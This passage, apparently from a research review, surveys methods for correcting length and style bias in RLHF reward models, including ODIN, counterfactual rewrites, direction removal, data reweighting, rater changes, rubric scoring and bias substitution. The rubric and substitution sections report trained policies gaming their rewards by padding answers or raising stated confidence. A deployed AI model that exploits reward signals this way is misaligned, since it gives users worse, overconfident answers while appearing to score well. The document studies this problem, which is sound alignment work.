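where $q$ is the quality score and $\ell$ the length score. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old should receive a large weight, because people usually want a fuller answer to it. A question about what makes garlic taste spicy should receive a small one. The extra heads add less than 1% to the time needed to score an answer.

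They compared this adaptive method with ODIN and with balancing, which selects training pairs so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. The table gives agreement with people's choices in the WebGPT data.

| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62% | 81% | 36% | 0.51 |
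| Balanced data | 59% | 56% | 63% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 58% | 55% | 61% | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 63% | 70% | 53% | −0.02 |

Balancing and ODIN both reduced overall accuracy, as the objection predicts, but the adaptive method did not. The adaptive method's scores had a correlation with length as close to zero as ODIN's. The two models score long answers very differently, so a correlation pooled over many prompts is a poor measure of whether a reward model uses length well.

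Bu and colleagues labelled the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and those in the fourth "length-neutral" according to which answer people had chosen, so the same question could fall under either label with different answers. The table therefore does not show that the third head recognises questions that need detail. A separate test on posts from four Reddit forums addresses this more directly, though four forums are a small sample. In forums where people's ratings followed length more closely, the adaptive model also relied more on length, and it tracked the differences between forums better than ODIN did.

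The gain over an uncorrected reward model was also inconsistent. The adaptive method was slightly less accurate than no correction with Llama 3 8B as the base model (63.3% against 64.5%) and on the Stack data, though it beat ODIN and balancing in both cases. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers to the uncorrected policy's in 37% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected policy's in 28%. ODIN's policy won 28% of its comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. The adaptive policy may have benefited from writing longer answers than ODIN's (228 tokens against 206), because the GPT-4o evaluation did not control for length.

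ODIN's results differ between studies. On the HH-RLHF data, it removed only part of the reward model's length bias, narrowing the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 to 19 percentage points for Qwen and from 33 to 20 for Gemma. On WebGPT, it slightly reversed the bias. The studies used different datasets and base models, and both treated ODIN as a baseline that the researchers hoped to beat.

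### Training on rewritten answers

Another approach is to add training pairs in which the answer with a given surface feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had used counterfactual pairs to show that reward models favor jargon and length, used similar rewrites to correct this bias. They selected pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected answer, and the chosen answer stayed the same. They retrained the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

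Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. The next table breaks down the change in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
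| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

All of the average improvement came from vagueness and jargon. The models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people on length may not have improved. On structure and sycophancy, agreement may have got slightly worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

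The reward model overcorrects because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the training pairs. The model therefore learns to penalize the feature whether or not people like it. This is useful for jargon, which people mostly rejected, but it also leads the model to penalize structure, which they mostly liked.

Even for jargon, the repair may have changed only how often the models choose it. Afterwards they chose the jargon version in about 22% of pairs, close to people's 21%. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree in about 34% of pairs at those rates. The published figures put the actual disagreement at 33% or more. So the models learned that jargon is usually unwelcome, but there is little sign that they learned to recognise when people want it.

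Kim and colleagues built their two kinds of counterfactual pair from 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer had won. GPT-4o-mini either changed an answer's length, for instance by cutting filler, or made its content worse at the same length, for instance by removing details. The researchers then checked whether a reward model's ranking of a pair reversed when only an answer's length changed. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of these rewrites reversed the ranking.

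For those pairs, they added two kinds of training example. Suppose the model preferred a long answer $A$ to a short answer $B$, but preferred $B$ once $A$ had been cut to $B$'s length. The first kind teaches the new model that $B$ beats the shortened $A$. The second teaches it that $A$ beats an equally long version of $A$ with worse content. This produced about 412,000 examples.

The label that $B$ is better came from the reward model being corrected, and no person judged the new pairs. This assumes that the model scores content well once lengths are equal. The method also requires the shortened answer to keep everything of value in the original. A classifier that checked whether the rewrites preserved the meaning rejected fewer than 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient.

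The results for the reward model are modest. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had clearly preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. Chance is 50%, so the correction removed the model's strong preference for length but added little else that would help it predict which answer people preferred. On the first version of RewardBench, every model compared, including the uncorrected one and a reimplementation of ODIN, averaged between 48% and 51%, which is also about chance.

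The trained policies are better evidence for the method. The policy trained with the corrected reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37% against answers from Llama 2 7B, up from 19%, and its answers were 45% shorter. ODIN's policy wrote answers about as short but had a length-controlled win rate of only 12%, so brevity alone does not explain the gain. It remains unclear how training with a reward model that does no better than chance on benchmarks produced a much better policy.

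### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, $h$, from which its last layer computes the score. They averaged $h$ over wordy correct solutions to school mathematics problems, subtracted the average over concise correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $p$, that stands for wordiness. The correction removes whatever part of an answer's representation lies along it:

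$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If the last layer computes the score as $v \cdot h$, the correction changes the score by $-(p \cdot h)(v \cdot p)$. The change is proportional to both the answer's wordiness by this measure, $p \cdot h$, and the weight the last layer gives wordiness, $v \cdot p$. Because that weight can be positive or negative, the same procedure can correct a reward model that favors long answers or one that penalizes them.

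They needed both. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before | After | Wordy correct solution, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
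| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised wordiness. AllenAI's model preferred a wordy correct solution to a wrong one only slightly more often than chance. The three Skywork models come from a series whose developers chose 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, partly by discarding biased ones. That series did very well on RM-Bench's tests of robustness to length and formatting. Correcting for one bias can evidently produce the opposite bias in a setting the developers did not test.

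The correction closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models. The older model had relied only on length, so the correction closed its gap by leaving it unable to recognise correct solutions of either kind.

Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, these newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This is consistent with their bias against wordy correct solutions, because good answers to many prompts are long, and a model that scores good answers highly will also score long ones higher on average. A developer who saw only the positive correlations might add a length penalty and make that bias worse. The correction that Fein and colleagues used slightly raised the correlations instead.

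The correction lowered accuracy only slightly. The average over the five models on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest loss among the newer models was about two points. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. The correction improved the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers for four of the five models, though this test used a new direction computed from the same kind of prompts. A direction learned from mathematics may not capture wordiness in a letter or an essay.

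Using this method, Fein and colleagues could not find a direction that reduced agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement when the users were right.

### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues changed how much each preference pair counts without changing the pairs themselves. They aimed to correct the reward model described earlier, which picked the correct answer 88% of the time in RM-Bench's easy cases, where that answer had the more elaborate style, and 42% of the time in its hard cases, where the incorrect answer did.

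To find out which training pairs caused the reliance on style, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If the versions that fit a particular pair well also tend to do badly on the hard cases, that pair probably encourages the reliance. They used this method to estimate how each of 74,508 pairs affects performance on the easy, normal and hard cases. They then solved for weights for the pairs that should make the model worse on the easy cases and better on the hard ones, and trained a new model with those weights. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs that received a negative weight, about 5% of the total.

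| RM-Bench cases | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (correct answer more elaborate) | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| Normal (same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| Hard (incorrect answer more elaborate) | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 |

A model that ignores style should lose accuracy on the easy cases, because style was helping it there. If the gaps between scores follow a normal distribution, as assumed earlier for this model, the new weights removed most of the influence of style but did not make the model better at recognising correct answers. The effect of a more elaborate style fell from between 0.61 and 0.73 standard deviations to between 0.13 and 0.33. The average lead of a correct answer over an incorrect one in the same style went from 0.54 to 0.50.

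The method also had a serious side effect that isn't visible in the averages. On RM-Bench prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse, accuracy fell from 96% to 52% when the full answer was also the more elaborate one. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and had reversed more than a quarter of them. Resetting these weights to 1 reduced the drop in accuracy from 44 percentage points to 13 and left the gain on the hard cases unchanged.

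In those pairs, the longer answer had won because it answered the question. The example shows how the objection about legitimate preferences applies in practice. It also shows an advantage of working with the data, since developers can look up the pairs that caused the problem.

Setting separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt avoided most of this damage. This approach gained 10.2 points on the hard cases and lost 5.6 on the easy ones. But it also reversed the labels of 18% of the training pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

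Both sets of gains may be somewhat overstated, because RM-Bench was used both to compute the weights and to measure the result, and RewardBench 2 was used to help choose the targets. Estimating the effects of the pairs took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Developers can reuse the weights, but the benefit varies by model. On the hard cases, the same weights raised scores by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but only 2.8 for a Llama model. SteerRM, a rival method, suppresses formatting features inside a trained model without retraining it. Its main version raised scores by up to 10.3 points.

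### What each method assumes

All of these methods need some assumption about which part of the preference for elaborate answers is a mistake.

| Method | Main assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval and style control | Length and style affect choices separately from quality | Systems that write more because they cover more lose credit |
| Flat length penalty | The bias grows equally with every token | The reward favours a length that nobody chose |
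| FiMi-RM | Average reward should not vary with length | The reward penalises length among equally informative answers |
| ODIN | Quality is uncorrelated with length | The discarded length score takes real preferences with it |
| Adaptive weight of Bu and colleagues | The prompt shows how much length should count | The reward favours padding on some prompts and penalises detail on others |
| Rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues | The added feature makes an answer worse | The model learns to reject features that people like |
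| Rewrites by Kim and colleagues | Rewriting keeps the content, and the old model judges content well at equal length | New labels repeat the old model's mistakes |
| Removed direction of Fein and colleagues | One direction captures wordiness and little else | The bias remains, or useful information goes with it |
| New weights of Wang and colleagues | The benchmark separates style from correctness in every kind of prompt | Pairs in which length accompanied a real advantage lose their influence |

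## Changing who rates and what they are asked

The corrections described so far start from finished labels, so developers have to guess which part of a preference for elaborate answers is a mistake. They can also change how people produce the labels. If raters treat length and jargon as signs of quality because they can't check an answer, expert raters and fact-checking tools should weaken the bias. If raters rely on a first impression of how easy an answer looks, more time or narrower questions should weaken it. Berlyne's theory allows that some raters simply enjoy elaborate text, and these changes might not affect them. They could check every claim in two answers, find both correct, and still choose the more elaborate one.

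### Expert raters

Readers with mathematical training gave no extra credit for a nonsense equation, but experienced lawyers still responded strongly to length, and doctors may too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between AI answers to medical questions, and found that the chosen answers tended to be longer.

The clinicians also scored answers for accuracy, harmlessness, clarity and completeness, and the researchers tested how well these scores and length predicted 5,168 of the choices. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, differences in accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.55, while differences in length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does.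 But their surface features include clarity and completeness, which are real merits in a medical answer, and the 0.59 doesn't show how much length contributed by itself. The two sets of features also overlap heavily, since together they reached only 0.73.

The clinicians rarely chose against their own scores. They chose the answer they had scored as less accurate in 2.1% of comparisons, and the one they had scored as more harmful in 4.0%. Ties were much more common, occurring in 37% of comparisons for accuracy and 42% for harmlessness. When scores tied, the clinicians had to choose on some other basis, so picking the fuller answer was not necessarily a mistake.

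Expertise matters more for some judgements than for others. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In 48% of the conversations where the typical expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed this way.

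*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long research answers, found that experts with less specific knowledge of the topic deferred to a model's answer more often than specialists did. An LLM judge also agreed more with these less specialized experts than with the specialists. Developers who pick raters for their agreement with an LLM judge could therefore end up with less expert raters.

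### Tools for checking facts

Specialists are expensive, so Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether an AI assistant could help ordinary raters check facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked paid online raters whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this work.

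The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, and raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, and did not detectably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were not reliably more accurate overall than unaided raters. They were right 84% to 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

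After more practice, unaided raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy across all 1,918 sentences, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

These results support giving raters evidence instead of conclusions. But participants didn't choose between whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether better checking weakens a preference for length. A long answer also contains more claims, and a rater with time to check only a few may still have to trust the rest.

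AI-written critiques could direct raters to the claims most worth checking. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes that one AI system attack a note and another defend it, so that raters don't judge it only by how persuasive it sounds. Jain and colleagues tested a similar idea by showing raters two opposing arguments, which neither helped nor hurt. They also cite an earlier experiment in which CriticGPT, a model that points out errors, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

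Critiques can also pull raters towards the critic's opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions anchored on them in a subjective labelling task. If the critic favours formatting, as several LLM judges do, its critiques could strengthen the bias they were meant to correct.

### Time, instructions and matched lengths

The French government runs a public site where people compare chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes it, warns that some visitors may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. The opening of an answer can also have too much influence. More reading time should help with both problems if raters use it to read. Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen raters more time on the same counterfactual pairs.

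Having raters listen to answers instead of reading them is another way to weaken a visual first impression. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who listened to answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them. This fits the idea that readers react to how long an answer looks. But long answers also take patience to listen to, which may have reduced their appeal.

Instructions are cheaper than either, but studies provide little evidence about their effect. Kapur and colleagues warned everyone in their caption experiment that long descriptions can contain less information. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their choices in detail. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the instructions, and telling people to look at formatting may have strengthened their preference for structure.

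Asking raters to explain their choices may itself improve their labels. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) required expert and general readers to give written explanations, citing earlier evidence that this makes labels more reliable and less biased. The researchers also excluded anyone who used AI to write the explanations.

Developers can also show raters only answers of similar length. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) did this with 167 pairs of fact-checking articles, and asked separately about clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. Matching stops raters from choosing an answer for its length, but it doesn't teach a reward model to ignore length. Suppose $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers with lengths $L_A$ and $L_B$, and the reward model adds a bonus $\lambda$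 per word. The difference in scores becomes

$$(r_A + \lambda L_A) - (r_B + \lambda L_B) = r_A - r_B \quad \text{whenever } L_A = L_B.$$

The labels fit every value of $\lambda$ equally well, so the reward model can keep whatever preference for length it inherited from its underlying language model. Developers would also need reliable labels for answers of different lengths.

### Rubrics against comparisons

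A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each worth a set number of points. A person or LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the points for those criteria are added up to give a score. Judging one criterion at a time should reduce the influence of first impressions, but it may not remove it, because a rater's overall impression can still affect the score on each criterion. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

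In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues compared rubric scoring with pairwise choices on 30 legal tasks. Each task had answers at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

| | Rubrics | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
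| Individual pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap in rank correlation is so wide partly because pooling magnifies a modest advantage. Raters made about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels in each task. If individual choices are independent and follow the intended order 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will follow it about 93% of the time. At 54%, a majority will follow it only about 64% of the time. Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes, but averaging has a similar effect.

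The comparison doesn't show which method gives better labels, because the answers meant to be better were almost always longer, and the lawyers no longer preferred them when the lengths were reversed. A method that made raters ignore length could therefore score worse on this test while producing better labels.

The rubrics' low correlation may mean that they reduced the lawyers' reliance on length, or that they missed real differences in quality. When Yang and colleagues compared answers on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so many criteria may have been too coarse to separate the answers. Scoring the reversed-length answers with the same rubrics would help distinguish the two explanations.

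When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the answers meant to be better earned more positive points, but deductions for faults offset the gain. Without the deductions, its scores followed the intended order much more closely. The answers meant to be better were also longer, so whether a rubric favors length may depend on how it balances credit for included content against penalties for faults.

### How rubrics can favour length

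Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the weight given to two kinds of rubric criteria, using 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight. Those that required something to be absent, such as false statements, held 8.6%. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

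A rubric with ten equally weighted criteria can favour longer answers if nine of them each require a particular fact and one requires that the answer contain no errors. An answer with five of the facts and no errors scores 0.6, while one with all nine facts and four errors scores 0.9. After the first error, further errors don't lower the score, but each extra paragraph may still raise it.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to score well on medical rubrics. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The weighted share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the weighted share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across versions of the same answer from different stages of training, length had a correlation of 0.53 with meeting presence criteria and almost no correlation with meeting absence criteria.

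Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubrics, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations and don't prove that the presence criteria caused the growth. The judges without rubrics were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, so some of their preference for the original came from those instructions. On HealthBench, the judges without rubrics favoured the original in only about 57% of the pairs with a clear winner under both methods.

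*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides more direct evidence by editing answers and rescoring them. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised scores in all four subjects, from 10.8 points in science to 22.7 in medicine. Naming an item on the rubric without analysing it raised scores about a third as much in medicine and had no detectable effect in science. The science criteria required specific steps, such as deriving a particular energy, so merely mentioning an item could not satisfy them.

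Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training with its own method shortened a model's average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and training with human-written rubrics shortened it to 425. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six LLM judges scored longer answers to the same question higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But a model whose answers ran to about 520 characters scored no better on average than one whose answers ran to about 230 (0.868 against 0.875). Longer answers to a question seem to have scored well because they met more criteria. The comparison between models is less conclusive, since a bonus for length could have hidden weaker content in the wordier model's answers.

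One possible fix is to change how rubric scores are combined. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Extra detail then can't compensate for a serious fault. This reduces the bias toward longer answers only if the essential criteria include accuracy and relevance, not just facts to mention.

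### Training people to follow a rule

Developers could train the raters instead of changing the form. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simple computer game. A delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People watched two short paths and chose between them.

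The researchers tried to get raters to choose by one of two rules. Partial return counts only the points earned along the path shown. Regret measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones. A path that collects a coin while driving away from the goal can do well on partial return and badly on regret.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices moved towards partial return? | Choices moved towards regret? |
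|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's value under the rule | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the value | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

In the study in the last row, some people were asked to choose the path with "better immediate outcomes" and others the one showing "better decision-making", while a control group said which they preferred. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to promote a third rule moved choices towards the regret rule instead. Labels that followed the intended rule more closely didn't always train a better reward model. Labels from people who had learned to calculate partial return gave worse results than the control group's.

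The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated labels from the same person as separate observations, so the results are less certain than they look. None of the participants judged text. Teaching raters to count each claim in an answer once, however many words it takes, might reduce length bias. But the regret training did not carry over to a new game, which suggests that raters may not keep applying a demanding rule when the topic changes.

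### Whose preferences the labels record

A critic could say that such training replaces people's preferences with the designer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. That defence works in the game because the researchers had taught everyone what each coin and move was worth. Nobody has assigned such values to the parts of an answer about exercise. Telling raters to ignore length could remind them that padding adds nothing, but it could also keep raters who want a fuller explanation, as many PRISM participants did, from expressing that preference.

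However, no way of asking is neutral. Rewording a question changed people's choices in the game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train an AI system. Preferences can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. That rate is consistent with each person having a favourite in every pair but choosing it only 80% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). Developers who reduce this noise are not necessarily overruling raters, but unstable preferences don't entitle developers to substitute their own taste.

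The criticism is much weaker against tools that give raters evidence, because a rater who reads a source and changes their mind does so for their own reasons. It is also weaker against separate ratings for correctness and appeal. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's choice only when the same clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for accuracy or harmlessness, which by their figures affects at most about 6% of choices. The designer still decides that safety outranks general preference, but does so openly, and anyone who would weigh the two differently can still use the original choices. When raters are told to ignore length, their original preferences are not recorded, so developers can't tell from the labels whether the instruction corrected a mistake or suppressed a preference.

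## Whether a correction removes a bias or moves it

A reward model can favour several surface features, but most repairs target only one, usually length. Training on the repaired reward still pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, so it may learn to exploit a feature that the repair left alone. In a May 2026 paper, Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution and argue that the usual checks cannot detect it, because developers run them on a fixed set of answers and not on the answers that the trained policy writes.

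### What a correction subtracts

The fixed set is the audit data. To measure how much a reward relies on each feature, Lamparth and colleagues find the linear formula that best predicts the scores of the audit answers. With length $L$ and expressed confidence $C$, both in standard deviations from their average, the formula is

$$r = g_L L + g_C C + e,$$

where $e$ is the part of the score that has no correlation with either feature. The coefficient $g_L$ is the reward's reliance on length. It gives the average rise in score for one more standard deviation of length when confidence stays the same. The simplest correction subtracts that term:

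$$r' = r - g_L L.$$

If a developer repeats the regression on the same answers, the coefficient for length will be exactly zero and the coefficient for confidence will be unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so it holds even if the correction ruins the policy.

The right coefficient may be different on other answers. In the earlier example, the reward model's bonus for length stops growing at 100 tokens. If every audit answer is shorter than that, subtracting 0.02 per token removes the bias completely from the audit answers. But if the policy writes answers of 100 to 300 tokens, the corrected reward penalises every extra token, although the original reward gave all those lengths the same bonus.

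### How removing one bonus can strengthen another

A correction can also have side effects when its coefficient is right for every answer, because features tend to occur together. Hedging takes words, so suppose that length and confidence have a correlation of $\rho = -0.5$ among the starting policy's answers. The reward gives $a = 0.2$ points per standard deviation of length and $b = 0.1$ per standard deviation of confidence, and the penalty strength is $\beta = 0.2$. If the features follow a normal distribution, the earlier formula for the best possible policy gives these averages after training:

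$$\text{mean } L = \frac{a + \rho b}{\beta}, \qquad \text{mean } C = \frac{b + \rho a}{\beta}.$$

| Reward | Reliance on length | Reliance on confidence | Mean length after training | Mean confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Length term subtracted | 0 | 0.1 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Length term subtracted twice | −0.2 | 0.1 | −1.25 | +1.0 |

Under the original reward, the length bonus favours hedged answers and the confidence bonus favours unhedged ones, so the two cancel and the policy's confidence does not change. When the length bonus is removed, nothing offsets the confidence bonus, and the policy's confidence rises by half a standard deviation. The audit correctly shows that the reward no longer relies on length and relies on confidence no more than before, but it does not reveal that the policy's answers will become more confident.

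The correlation could also help. If longer answers tended to be more confident, with $\rho = 0.5$, the same correction would reduce mean confidence from 1.0 to 0.5.

### Success, substitution, overcorrection or no effect

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check for changes in the true reward, meaning the actual quality of the answers, and in the average of any other spurious feature.

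| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. Or the feature may have carried real information about quality, as length does when longer answers contain more, in which case even a weak correction does some harm. The same correction can also be classified differently depending on the audit data, because the coefficient it subtracts may depend on which answers and whose labels the developers used.

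The right-hand column is broader than the word "substitution" suggests. A change in either direction counts, so a length correction that also made the policy less sycophantic would count as a success with a side effect. By default, the researchers ignore changes within statistical error when they use real data. That margin shrinks as the sample grows, so a large enough study could put almost any correction in the right-hand column. They also offer a margin based on the size of the change, which would be more useful for judging whether a side effect matters.

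### Why scores on audit answers are not enough

The paper's central proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction, true reward and audit answers, and differ only in the starting policy. Every answer has some amount of length, confidence and quality. The true reward depends on quality alone, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length.

| Longer answers from the starting policy tend to be | Effect of the correction after training | Outcome |
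|---|---|---|
| Worse, and neither more nor less confident | Quality rises | Success |
| Worse and more confident | Quality rises, confidence falls | Success with a side effect |
| Slightly better and more confident | Quality falls slightly, confidence falls | Harmful substitution |
| Better, and neither more nor less confident | Quality falls | Overcorrection |

The audit answers and their scores are identical in the four cases, so any number a developer computes from them is identical too, including accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench. This would hold even if the developer knew the true quality of every audit answer. Adding features or harder pairs to the benchmark doesn't help, because the missing information is which features tend to occur together in the answers of the policy the developer will train.

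The proof shows that audit scores can't guarantee success, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. The proof also assumes that the audit answers come from a source other than the starting policy. A developer who audits the starting policy's own answers and knows $\beta$ can estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. This works poorly when training leads to answers that the starting policy almost never writes.

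A second theorem states that testing both trained policies on their own answers is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This nearly restates the definitions, since the outcomes depend only on the average quality and average features of those answers. The theorem's conditions are hard to meet, because developers need a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of the spurious features. Averages can also hide changes, for example if a policy becomes more confident on half its answers and less confident on the other half.

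### A length penalty in a real training run

To see whether substitution occurs in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had corrected, scored the answers. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer. They trained the model with four random seeds at each penalty setting, for a total of 12 runs.

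They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. The table gives averages, with 95% intervals for the main results.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers to ordinary prompts (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
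| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers that became wrong after the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

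With the strongest penalty, the model gave shorter answers, was wrong more often on TriviaQA, and was slightly more confident. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. MMLU scores alone would not have shown this damage. The last row measures a form of sycophancy, which did not clearly change.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. This explanation is plausible because earlier studies they cite found that reward models score the same answer higher when it states higher confidence, and that models write more when they are uncertain. A length penalty might therefore remove hedging, which the reward model already scored lower.

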